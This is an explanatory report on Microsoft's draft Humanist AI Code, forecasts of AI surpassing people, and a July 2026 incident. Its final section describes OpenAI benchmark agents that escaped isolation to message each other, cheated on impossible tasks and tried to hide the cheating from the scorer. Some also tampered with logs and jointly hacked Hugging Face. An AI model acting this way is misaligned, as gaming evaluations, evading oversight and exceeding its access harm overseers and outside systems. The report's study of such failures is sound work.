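# Why Microsoft says it wrote the Humanist AI Code: superhuman AI and hacking by AI agents

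## What is the Humanist AI Code, and what reasons did Microsoft give for it?

The Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a draft set of rules for the artificial intelligence models that Microsoft builds itself. The company published it on 14 September 2026 and asked the public to comment. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and much of it concerns human control. A model that follows the code accepts correction and shutdown, keeps its reasoning visible and refuses to help anyone with cyberattacks (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, have presented the code as a response to the prospect of AI surpassing people at most tasks within a decade, and to recent large, coordinated attacks in which AI agents broke into real computer systems.

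The division, called Microsoft AI, began making its own models fairly late. Microsoft relied heavily on its partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until it released its first fully in-house models in August 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft is exploiting legal fears to sell its powerful new AI model*. The two companies have gradually drifted apart since. The in-house models have names beginning with MAI. A later batch of seven included MAI-Thinking-1, the division's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers), according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), the post announcing the code, lists five current models, one each for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. The code applies only to MAI models. Microsoft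 also sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which write their own rules.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, alone or with other agents. It can run a program, look at the result and decide what to do next without a person approving each step. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which programmers use inside GitHub Copilot and the editor VS Code, is one such model. A chatbot's bad answer mostly does harm when a person acts on it, but an agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Developers who think they have aligned a model still want a reliable way to stop it, because they may be wrong.

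### What the draft governs, and when

*Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the code's single overriding objective, that people must keep "meaningful control over AI" so that it can help them live healthier, happier and more productive lives. The blogger Reece (2026) quoted Microsoft's starting premise, that "people matter more than AI", and read it as a rejection of the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. That reading looks right, since in the passages Tilo quotes, Microsoft states that AI is not conscious and rejects both legal personhood for AI and the suggestion that models might deserve welfare or rights. This philosophical position bears on control because a company that grants a model no interests of its own has no reason to weigh the model's objections to being switched off.

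Suleyman described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A constitution in this sense is a text that sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the best-known one some years ago. Developers can use a constitution to write training examples and grade the model's answers, which makes the behaviour they want more likely. This training gives weaker assurance than ordinary software that blocks an action outright, and the model can still depart from the text under pressure.

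Microsoft's draft also sets a chain of command, the order in which a model ranks instructions from its developer, the business that deploys it and the user. The code takes precedence over user preferences. Gibson reports that text a model finds on a web page or in a data file has no authority to change the core rules.

Microsoft calls the Humanist AI Code "the primary governing document" for how it trains MAI models, and says the code also applies to technical controls, monitoring and organisational culture. But it says the code does not replace its other safety, legal and governance processes. It names several safeguards that work alongside the code, including system instructions (which a model receives before a conversation begins), classifiers (programs that sort a model's inputs or outputs, for instance to catch dangerous ones) and procedures for responding to incidents. On paper, these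 safeguards could still work if training fails.

According to the preface, Microsoft planned to use a revised version of the code to guide its model development in 2027 and beyond, although the draft refers to "how we train MAI models" in the present tense. The consultation on the draft lasts six weeks, from 14 September to 26 October, and Microsoft planned to publish the revised version "toward the end of the year". The MAI models available in September 2026 therefore came before any finished code, and their behaviour is not evidence for or against it. The revision may also change any of the wording quoted from the draft.

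### The forecast about superhuman AI

Microsoft states its worry about very capable AI in the code itself. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes a sentence in which Microsoft describes "containing, controlling, and aligning such a powerful force" as one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced. MediaPost, in its own words, identifies this force as superintelligent AI systems that "will surpass human performance in most tasks" in the next decade.

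It is unclear how confident Microsoft is in this forecast. The trade publication MediaPost put the sentence about control in quotation marks but not the forecast, so "will" may be Microsoft's own word or a reporter's replacement for "could". The quoted sentence doesn't settle the matter, since a company can call the control of superintelligence a great challenge while thinking its arrival merely possible. The evidence supports only the claim that Microsoft, in the code, treats AI that outperforms people at most tasks as a prospect for the next ten years.

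The difference between "will" and "could" matters far less for writing rules than for citing Microsoft as a forecaster. Even if Microsoft's leaders put the chance of superintelligence by 2036 at only one in five, they would have good reason to decide in advance how such a system should respond to a shutdown order, because deciding takes little effort now and may be hard later. But saying "will" rather than "could" commits the company to a prediction that can turn out false, and readers are entitled to ask what it is based on.

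The other terms are also vague. "Superintelligence" here means AI that surpasses human performance at most tasks. That is a low bar by the field's standards, since others reserve the word for systems that far exceed the best human minds in practically every area. It is unclear whether "most tasks" includes physical work, and whether the AI has to beat a typical worker or an expert. A system that only does office work might qualify if physical work doesn't count, but otherwise it would also need capable robots. "In the next decade" most naturally means by about 2036, though it could also mean the 2030s.

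Microsoft is also trying to build the technology it is warning about. When the seven models came out, TechRadar reported that Suleyman had said Microsoft is working towards "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. This work gives Suleyman's team some inside knowledge of how fast the technology is advancing. It also gives the company a commercial reason to talk up where the technology is heading, so the forecast should be discounted a little.

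### The hacking by AI agents

The worry about hacking has a different source, the speed of AI progress. Suleyman explained it most clearly in an interview with *Fortune*, published on the day of the code's release (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He said that a few years ago models struggled to produce a single coherent sentence, but now they can write flawless code and breach systems. The article gives the example of the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

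Herrera paraphrases Suleyman here, so it is unclear whether Suleyman brought up Hugging Face or Herrera added the example. In the words Herrera quotes directly, Suleyman makes a milder claim, that whoever can write code "can create all kinds of applications and systems". Herrera later summarizes a string of incidents in which swarms of rogue agents hacked online platforms and communicated secretly on message boards, but does not attribute this summary to Suleyman.

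The code bars MAI models from helping with hacking. Gibson lists exploit code, intrusion procedures, target planning and evasion techniques among the things that they may not provide. This shows what Microsoft wanted to prevent, but not which events it had in mind. A ban on assisting cyberattacks would belong in a document like this even if no AI agent had ever attacked anybody. None of the passages that Tilo, Reece and MediaPost quote from the code mentions an attack by agents. Tilo connects that month's slowdown debate with growing alarm over models "going rogue" and cites Hugging Face, but this is the reporter's background, not Microsoft's text.

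The two reasons are not equally well documented. The code itself discusses the challenge of controlling superintelligence. The hacking reason comes from what Suleyman told a journalist, partly in the journalist's paraphrase, and it is unclear from those reports whether Microsoft also put it in writing, in the code or in the accompanying post. That is no reason to think the worry about hacking is insincere, but the reporting doesn't support a flat statement such as "the code cites the Hugging Face attack."

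In the interview, Suleyman connected the two worries. He told Herrera that people are "genuinely concerned about the pace of progress" and that the industry lacks "sufficient alignment" on the principle that technology exists to serve humanity. "Alignment" here means agreement among companies, not the technical sense given earlier. He added that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". On this account, a successful break-in by agents is an early and fairly small case of the loss of control that superintelligence would make much worse.

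Suleyman distanced himself from the most alarming version of the argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10%, which Suleyman called "not really a helpful frame". His stated case for the code depends only on the claim that people might fail to control very capable systems, which a reader can accept without holding any view about extinction.

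### How the code came about

Reuters reported that the document had been in the works for five to six months. Counting back from mid-September, the work began between mid-March and mid-April 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack could have become a reason to continue the work but cannot have started it.

The attack may still have influenced the code. By July the drafters had perhaps two months left, enough time to tighten or add a rule, and the attack would have made it easier to argue for strict wording inside the company. Some of the rules fit the incident well. Reuters describes several as an effort to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. These are the bans on resisting correction or shutdown, the demand for communication that people can understand, and the principle that any violation of the code counts as a failure.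 Under that last principle, a model that breaks a rule to finish its task has failed at the task. But researchers were worrying about AI systems that pursue a goal by harmful means long before the summer of 2026, so the fit is only weak evidence that the incident led to these rules.

Suleyman made humanist superintelligence his division's public goal in November 2025, months before the drafting began. Of the two reasons, only the concern with superintelligence could therefore have prompted the work.

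Tilo reports that Microsoft consulted AI experts, business leaders, and specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and linguistics. It also held focus groups with members of the public. That much consultation is hard to arrange in a few weeks, which fits the longer history that Reuters gives.

### The week of release

The code appeared within days of a *Fortune* report on 9 September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon said that employees at Anthropic were "genuinely terrified" by the speed of progress, and told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future if the pace did not slow.

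On Friday 11 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, hinted in an interview with *Fortune* that AI companies would soon announce a collaboration. The next day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay with a plan for slowing AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards that would limit the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Tilo notes that Amodei wanted companies to take the time to align and safeguard their models, not to halt training. Earlier that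 month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

That weekend President Trump dismissed the alarm, calling the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blaming "negative forces". Microsoft published its code on Monday. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) discussed the release alongside calls by Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk for slower development, and reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

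The drafting history shows that Microsoft did not write the code in response to that week's events, although they may have influenced the release date or how Suleyman talked about the code. The code also covers different issues from the slowdown proposals. Amodei's plan concerns how fast companies build models and who checks their work, while the code concerns how a model behaves once it is built, so a company could adopt either without the other.

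Suleyman told Herrera that the time had come for companies to coordinate, which he said means "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". But he said laboratories had floated the idea of embedded evaluators for years and still had to find a neutral third party, work out what embedded evaluation would look like, set a starting date and resolve the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join any pact. AI executives had previously suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent, because competitors who agree to hold back may break US antitrust law. Trump's remarks that weekend gave them little reason to expect that consent soon.

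## How likely is AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade?

The forecast that MediaPost reported could be modest or very bold, depending on what "most tasks" means. AI has arguably met it already under the easiest interpretation. The hardest interpretation also requires capable robots, and the evidence for that interpretation is far weaker.

### What "most tasks" could mean

Long tasks are a better test of the forecast than short ones. Closing a company's accounts for the year involves many small tasks, such as entering receipts, but it also takes someone who notices that a supplier has billed twice and knows who to call about it. If we count only the small tasks, AI could surpass people at nine-tenths of an accountant's tasks and still be unable to do the accountant's work.

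"Most" could refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020) estimated from descriptions of US occupations that people could do 37% of jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. Work that can be done from home isn't quite the same as work that software can do, and jobs that can't be done from home, such as nursing and building, also include paperwork. Still, the estimate suggests that AI confined to a computer would fall somewhat short of doing most work in the United States, and further short in poorer countries, which have fewer desk jobs. If Microsoft meant most tasks across the whole economy, AI would have to surpass people at some physical or face-to-face tasks too.

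The likelihood also depends on which people AI must surpass. The average adult cannot draft a commercial lease or repair a database, and current models do both tolerably well, so the forecast is nearly trivial for computer work if the standard is the average person. An employer would compare the model with someone who does the task for a living. Surpassing the world's best specialist at each task would be much harder still.

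Suleyman's published definitions of superintelligence vary. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay published on Microsoft AI's website on 6 November, Suleyman (2025) described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. The next day, in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) defined superintelligence as the point at which AI exceeds human-level performance at all tasks. He also wrote there that people will always be unique in some ways, which is hard to reconcile with AI outperforming them at all tasks.

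The code's lower bar of "most tasks" is close to what others in the industry call AGI, which Fortune (2025) defined as a system as capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks. The word "superintelligence" therefore makes the forecast sound more extreme than it is, and it is fairer to compare the forecast with other people's predictions for AGI.

The most natural reading of the claim is probably that by about 2036 AI will be able to do more than half of the work people now do for pay better than a competent professional. That would require models to handle nearly all long computer projects, including those where nobody can quickly check the answer, and machines to do a fair amount of ordinary manual work. The claim could be true without anyone losing a job. A law firm, for example, might keep employing junior lawyers for years after a model could draft better than they do, because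 its clients want a person to be responsible for the work.

### Suleyman's shorter forecasts

Suleyman has made much more aggressive predictions than the one in the code. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within a year or 18 months. That period ends between February and August 2027. He named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management as vulnerable. The widely repeated remark about white-collar work is therefore genuine, but it was about tasks, not whole jobs.

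On 7 December 2026, at a *Fortune* conference in San Francisco, Suleyman said models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". He thought this likely in 2027 and certain by 2028. Lichtenberg calls this slightly looser than the February forecast, and the dates and the phrase "many, if not most" support that description.

The larger difference is that "fully automated" means AI does the work instead of people, whereas "exceed human-level performance" concerns only how good the work is. A firm may automate a task with software that is worse than its staff if the software is cheap enough, and may leave people doing a task that software does better. The December forecast drops the claim about what firms will do, which was the least plausible part of the February one. For the February forecast to come true, offices would have to hand over most of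 their computer work by August 2027. They very probably won't, because companies take longer than that to buy, test and trust even good software.

These short forecasts are consistent with the code's decade if the code covers more kinds of work. Suleyman was talking about digital knowledge work, so the years after 2028 would allow time for robots and in-person work. If the code's "most tasks" means only computer work, Suleyman, its chief sponsor, expects AI to surpass people about eight years before the decade ends. The forecasts would still be compatible, because anything that happens by 2028 also happens within ten years, but the decade would not be his own best guess. Microsoft may also prefer a date that more of its staff and outside advisers can accept, although no one there has given this as the reason.

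Suleyman bases his prediction of rapid progress mostly on computing power. He said people who worked in AI between 2010 and 2020 were "living in the flat part of the exponential", when capability repeatedly rose tenfold without much effect on the world. Since then, he said, there have been three or four more tenfold improvements, and training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system". He called language, code, mathematics, images, video and audio "trivial, almost zero marginal cost capabilities". That may be true of producing a page of text or a picture, but not of finished professional work, at which the best models still fail more often than they succeed.

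Other senior people in the industry expect something similar. In the September essay that Tilo quotes, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote about preserving human agency "in a world where most tasks could be performed by AI". The quoted passage gives no date, and AI could perform a task without surpassing people at it.

### How well AI does computer work

The most useful measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task took people. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, although the model may need only minutes.

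In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. It also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

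Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested something closer to ordinary paid work. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, data analysis, video animation and game development, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Human judges decided whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

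That is a very large rise for thirteen months, and it is the best single piece of evidence for the forecast, because real clients had paid for the work and the models are compared with professionals. But the best model still falls short on almost three projects in five. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so the high score depends on one system. A score above 50% would mean that AI matched professionals on most of these projects, which is still a little short of surpassing them. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, while much of the work inside a company consists of finding out what needs to be done.

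The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a broader range of abilities. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, and a week later Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain is about four months' progress at that rate.

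The index is good evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but it can't show when AI will surpass people. Epoch set the scale by assigning scores to two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and no score represents a human professional. Even if a model gained another 50 points, the index alone wouldn't show whether it was better than an accountant.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

Many people in the field think a decade is a long time, and extrapolating the growth in time horizons shows why. A working year of 50 40-hour weeks is 2,000 hours. That is about 74 times METR's 27 hours, or roughly 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would reach a full working year in about 22 months, or around September 2028.

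The result depends on the doubling time, but not strongly. In March 2025 METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. At that slower rate, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2030. It would reach 2,000 hours after the end of 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than about 19 months, which is more than five times the current figure.

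One good reason not to take the date literally is that it assumes a 50% success rate, and few managers would hand over a year's work with an even chance of failure. In METR's 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. If that ratio of four still held, reaching the same horizon at 80% reliability would take two more doublings, or another seven months. A hospital or a bank would want much better than 80%, and nobody knows how far the horizon shrinks at 99%.

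A 2,000-hour horizon would also be hard to measure. METR would have to pay skilled people to spend a working year on each of many test tasks. Well before horizons reach that length, estimates will rest on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. Very few test tasks include the changes that happen over a year of real work, such as colleagues leaving, the budget changing or the client deciding that the original request was a mistake.

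The extrapolation could also be too slow. A year-long project breaks down into shorter pieces, so a model that could reliably divide up the work and check each part might suddenly go from week-long tasks to year-long ones. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

The more serious problem is that software tasks with checkable answers are unusual. A model writing a program can run it, see that it fails and try again. Developers can also generate such tasks in large numbers and train models on the models' correct solutions. No comparable test exists for whether a teacher has explained fractions well to a particular child, or whether a company should open an office in Lagos. The freelance projects suggest that the difference is large. Half of them took the professional less than about 12 hours, well within a 27-hour horizon, yet the best model produced acceptable work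 on fewer than half. A 2,000-hour horizon in software would probably come with great progress elsewhere, but it wouldn't by itself make AI better than people at most tasks.

### Physical work

The evidence on physical work is much more limited. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. It reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

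This is a striking result for models that people use mostly for writing and programming. It suggests that some of the general ability behind their progress on computer work carries over to controlling a body, so robotics may not need a separate breakthrough. But the robot was simulated, and a controller that works in simulation can fail on a real machine, where surfaces slip and motors wear. Ten tasks are also a tiny sample of what cleaners, electricians and care workers do in a day, and a robot that failed at two jobs in five would need a person to supervise it.

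A single round of results can't show a trend, so we can't estimate when a robot might be able to rewire a house as well as we can estimate when a software horizon might reach a year. The forecast is about ability, so it doesn't require millions of robots by 2036. A few that outdo tradespeople across a wide range of jobs would be enough. That is possible within ten years, but present evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

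### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasters' track records matter because so much depends on judgement. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the most accurate, though they expected slightly too much.

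Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

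This record should make people slower to dismiss Microsoft's forecast as hype. It also gives some support to Suleyman's forecast, though that should be adjusted for the optimism Todd found among company leaders. But eighteen months is a short record for judging a ten-year forecast. Benchmark scores and revenue are also easier to predict and measure than skill at "most tasks", and a forecaster who was right about AI's progress in mathematics might be quite wrong about its progress in manual work such as plumbing.

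Surveys of researchers give later dates. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for every task at 2060.

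A gap of 69 years between two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that small changes in wording greatly affected their answers. The survey was also done in autumn 2023, before reasoning models and almost all the results described above. With those limits, the answers imply a 10% to 50% chance that AI surpasses people at *every* task by 2036. Surpassing them at most tasks is easier and should come sooner. Todd's finding that experts' forecasts have been too slow is another reason to raise the estimate.

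### The case for a slower path

A sceptic can accept all of the recent progress. The best sceptical argument is that progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check, and that the remaining tasks are harder to check. On this view, the software trend could continue for years while AI improved slowly at managing people, caring for patients or deciding what is worth doing. METR found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, but it doesn't show that models are improving as fast at those tasks as at easily scored ones.

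Computing power may also grow more slowly than it has. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years. Companies could get there sooner by using a larger share of their chips for one training run or by running it for longer. But the thousandfold increase that Suleyman described as baked in still seems more likely in the early 2030s than in 2028. This counts against Suleyman's short timeline, but much less against a timeline of a decade.

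It also takes a long time to turn a system that usually works into one that people can rely on. Google's self-driving cars were on public roads by 2010, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Engineers spent most of that decade on rare situations. Work in hospitals, courts and building sites also involves many rare situations, and a mistake there can kill someone or lose a great deal of money. If other physical work takes as long to get right as driving did, people will still be doing much of it in 2036.

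If these arguments are right, AI could surpass people at most computer work several years later than it otherwise would, but still within the decade. AI will very likely do most such work better than a competent professional by 2036, barring a war, a lasting halt to development or some other large interruption. For all paid work, including physical work, the chance is perhaps a little better than even. This estimate is much less secure because it depends largely on how far the progress in software carries over to robots.

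### Capability and control

Even if the forecast is right, such AI would not necessarily be hard to control. Chess programs have beaten every human player for about two decades, and anyone can stop one by closing the window. A system can also be hard to control without being very capable. Simple computer worms have spread across the world even though their makers wanted to stop them. To conclude from the forecast that AI needs the "meaningful control" that Tilo quotes from the code, Microsoft needs the further premise that highly capable AI may act against what people want in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop.

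Greater capability does make that premise more worrying. People find it hard to check work that is better than their own, and a system that plans well can find more ways around an obstacle. Suleyman made this connection in December, when he told the *Fortune* audience that future models would be "incredible planners" and that safety, alignment and containment were therefore the priority. But an excellent planner might also be better at understanding what people want, and easier to instruct. Whether it would accept correction depends on how its developers train it, what they let it access and what safeguards they add. The benchmarks above don't measure any of these.

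## Which hacking by AI agents was Microsoft pointing to, and what happened?

Suleyman pointed to an attack in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The attack supports Microsoft's argument because it is direct evidence that people can lose control of capable AI. By the time the code came out, models from other companies had also broken into real systems, and criminals and government hackers had been using AI agents for at least a year. But the Hugging Face attack is the only case that the reports connect to Suleyman by name.

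### The attack that Microsoft's executives named

Suleyman discussed the attack with the *Financial Times* in late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed it. According to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he called the attack an important lesson and a warning sign. He said such powerful tools need extreme care, and that precaution would matter more as models became stronger.

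Suleyman returned to the Hugging Face attack on the day Microsoft published the code. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees*, quotes him telling Reuters that "it is a warning shot" and that laboratories should now coordinate to "ensure that we have control of this technology". Herrera's paraphrase in *Fortune* left it somewhat unclear who had brought up Hugging Face, but the Reuters interview and the July remarks leave very little doubt that Suleyman saw the attack as a reason for stricter control.

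Nadella had also mentioned it on Microsoft's earnings call on 29 July, but he drew a more commercial lesson. He told investors that customers should keep an AI system's memory and context outside the model, so that they can replace any model that goes wrong. The advice is sensible, and it also suits Microsoft, which, as Duprey notes, offers more than 11,000 models on one platform.

These remarks are the only link between Hugging Face and the code, because Gibson's summary of the written text mentions no incident. Kovacs (2026) adds in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that the text distinguishes defensive research from operational attack capability. Microsoft did respond to the danger in other documents. Miranda (2026) reported on 5 August in *Microsoft ya tiene claro qué hacer* that Microsoft had published guidance on containing autonomous agents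 to prevent hacks.

In the spring, when work on the code was starting, Microsoft's security staff described a different danger, that of people using AI to carry out attacks. *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, found that most malicious use of AI consisted of producing text, code or media. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), published in April, added that people, not fully autonomous systems, were typically still running these attacks. If the drafters had hacking in mind at that stage, they were probably thinking mostly of people misusing AI.

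Suleyman's emphasis also seems to have changed. The July report presents the attack as a warning about the rise of AI cyberattacks, and the interview coincided with Microsoft's launch of a security model. By September he was using the same attack to argue that companies might lose control of their systems. The agents' actions fit the September argument much better.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break into software. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and the records of their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt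 works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks could only fail or cheat, and many looked for a way to cheat.

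OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board and had sent over a thousand messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

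The agents soon had a cheat that worked for every task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, puts this within four hours. The agents could then have submitted the right flag without breaking into anything, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

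Because of this mistake, the agents spent most of the next two days trying to make cheating look like honest work. They researched ways to tamper with the programs they were supposed to attack, the records of their own activity and the scoring. One agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

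The agents also developed ways of working together that nobody had designed. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the group could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and began on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon, roughly 700 agents were taking part, the vast majority of those using the board. The investigators estimate that about 60% of the board's messages and files then concerned the attack. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, but the investigators could not establish why. The board was much less active by the end of 13 July.

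### Why they did it

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, summarising OpenAI's first disclosure, reported that agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the scorer worked.

The later explanation is more convincing because the agents could already produce the flags, so a stolen list of answers would have been of little use to them. It is also more worrying, because the agents were trying to find out how to deceive the people running the test, which is worse than taking a shortcut by stealing answers. Believing that a scorer would check their work, they put far more effort into hiding the cheat instead of reporting honestly that a task was impossible.

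The investigators found agents that recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined the attack anyway, so the attack did not result from misunderstood instructions. At least one agent refused. The LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes an excerpt that paraphrases its reasoning, in which it identified another agent's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Agents could therefore notice the problem and stay out, but very few of those on the board seem to have done so.

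Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, well over half joined the attack, even though some of the others may have stopped running before it began. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in total, so no more than about 6% used the board and 3.5% took part in the attack. But most of the rest probably never came across the board, and many had tasks they could complete. The proportion among agents that used the board is therefore better evidence of how such agents behave when they have both a reason to cheat and other agents to cheat with.

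Unlike seven hundred human hackers, the seven hundred agents were copies of a few models, so many of them probably shared any disposition that one had. The attack may therefore reflect a flaw in the training of one or two models, which makes it weaker evidence about AI in general than one might assume from the number of agents. Such a flaw is also dangerous in practice, because a company that runs thousands of copies of one reckless model may have very few others who would object, as many colleagues usually would if one employee were reckless.

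### How good the evidence is

The investigators had unusually good access, spending six days at OpenAI and examining the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

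There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. The basic story holds up despite this, because the agents they studied documented it at length in their own messages. Figures such as the 60% of messages about the attack are rougher, because they rely on software to sort the messages into categories.

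Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies refuse. That criticism of the arrangement seems fair, although the findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

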